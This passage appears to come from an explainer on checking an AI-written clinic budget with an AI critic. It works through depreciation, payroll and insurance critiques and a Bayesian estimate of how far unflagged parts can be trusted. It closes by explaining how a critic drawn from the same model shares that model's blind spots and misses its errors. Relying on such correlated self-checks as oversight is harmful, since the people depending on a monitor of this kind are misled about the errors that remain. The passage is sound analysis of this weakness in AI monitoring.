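- **Equipment:** The £60,000 ultrasound machine should lose its value over five years instead of ten, which would raise the yearly charge from £6,000 to £12,000. She can't judge this and asks an accountant.
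- **Income and payroll:** The income assumes Saturday opening, but the payroll doesn't. She compares the two and upholds the critique, which adds £55,000.
- **Omissions:** The budget contains no insurance. She upholds the critique and adds the £9,000 premium.

The £40,000 surplus has become a £30,000 deficit, or £36,000 if the accountant agrees about the machine. The manager already knows enough to reject the advice to hire a physiotherapist without having read most of the 300 rows.

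The critic reported nothing about her seven remaining parts. Suppose that 20% of parts contain a flaw, that the critic catches 80% of the flawed ones, and that it raises a false objection to 30% of the sound ones. Then 4% of all parts are flawed but get no critique (0.2 × 0.2), and 56% are sound and get no critique (0.8 × 0.7). A part without a critique therefore has a 0.04/0.60, or 6.7%, chance of being flawed. If the errors are independent, the chance that all seven are sound is 62%, compared with 21% if no critic had looked at them. If she has an hour to spare, she should probably spend it on whichever of the seven involves the most money.

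These figures assume that the critic's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the budget, which is doubtful if one model wrote, split and criticised the budget. In the peer-review case, the AI found nothing wrong when it checked its own critique. If the clinic's model has the wrong rate for employers' tax, it will use that rate in the budget and miss the error as a critic, however finely the decomposer splits the rows.
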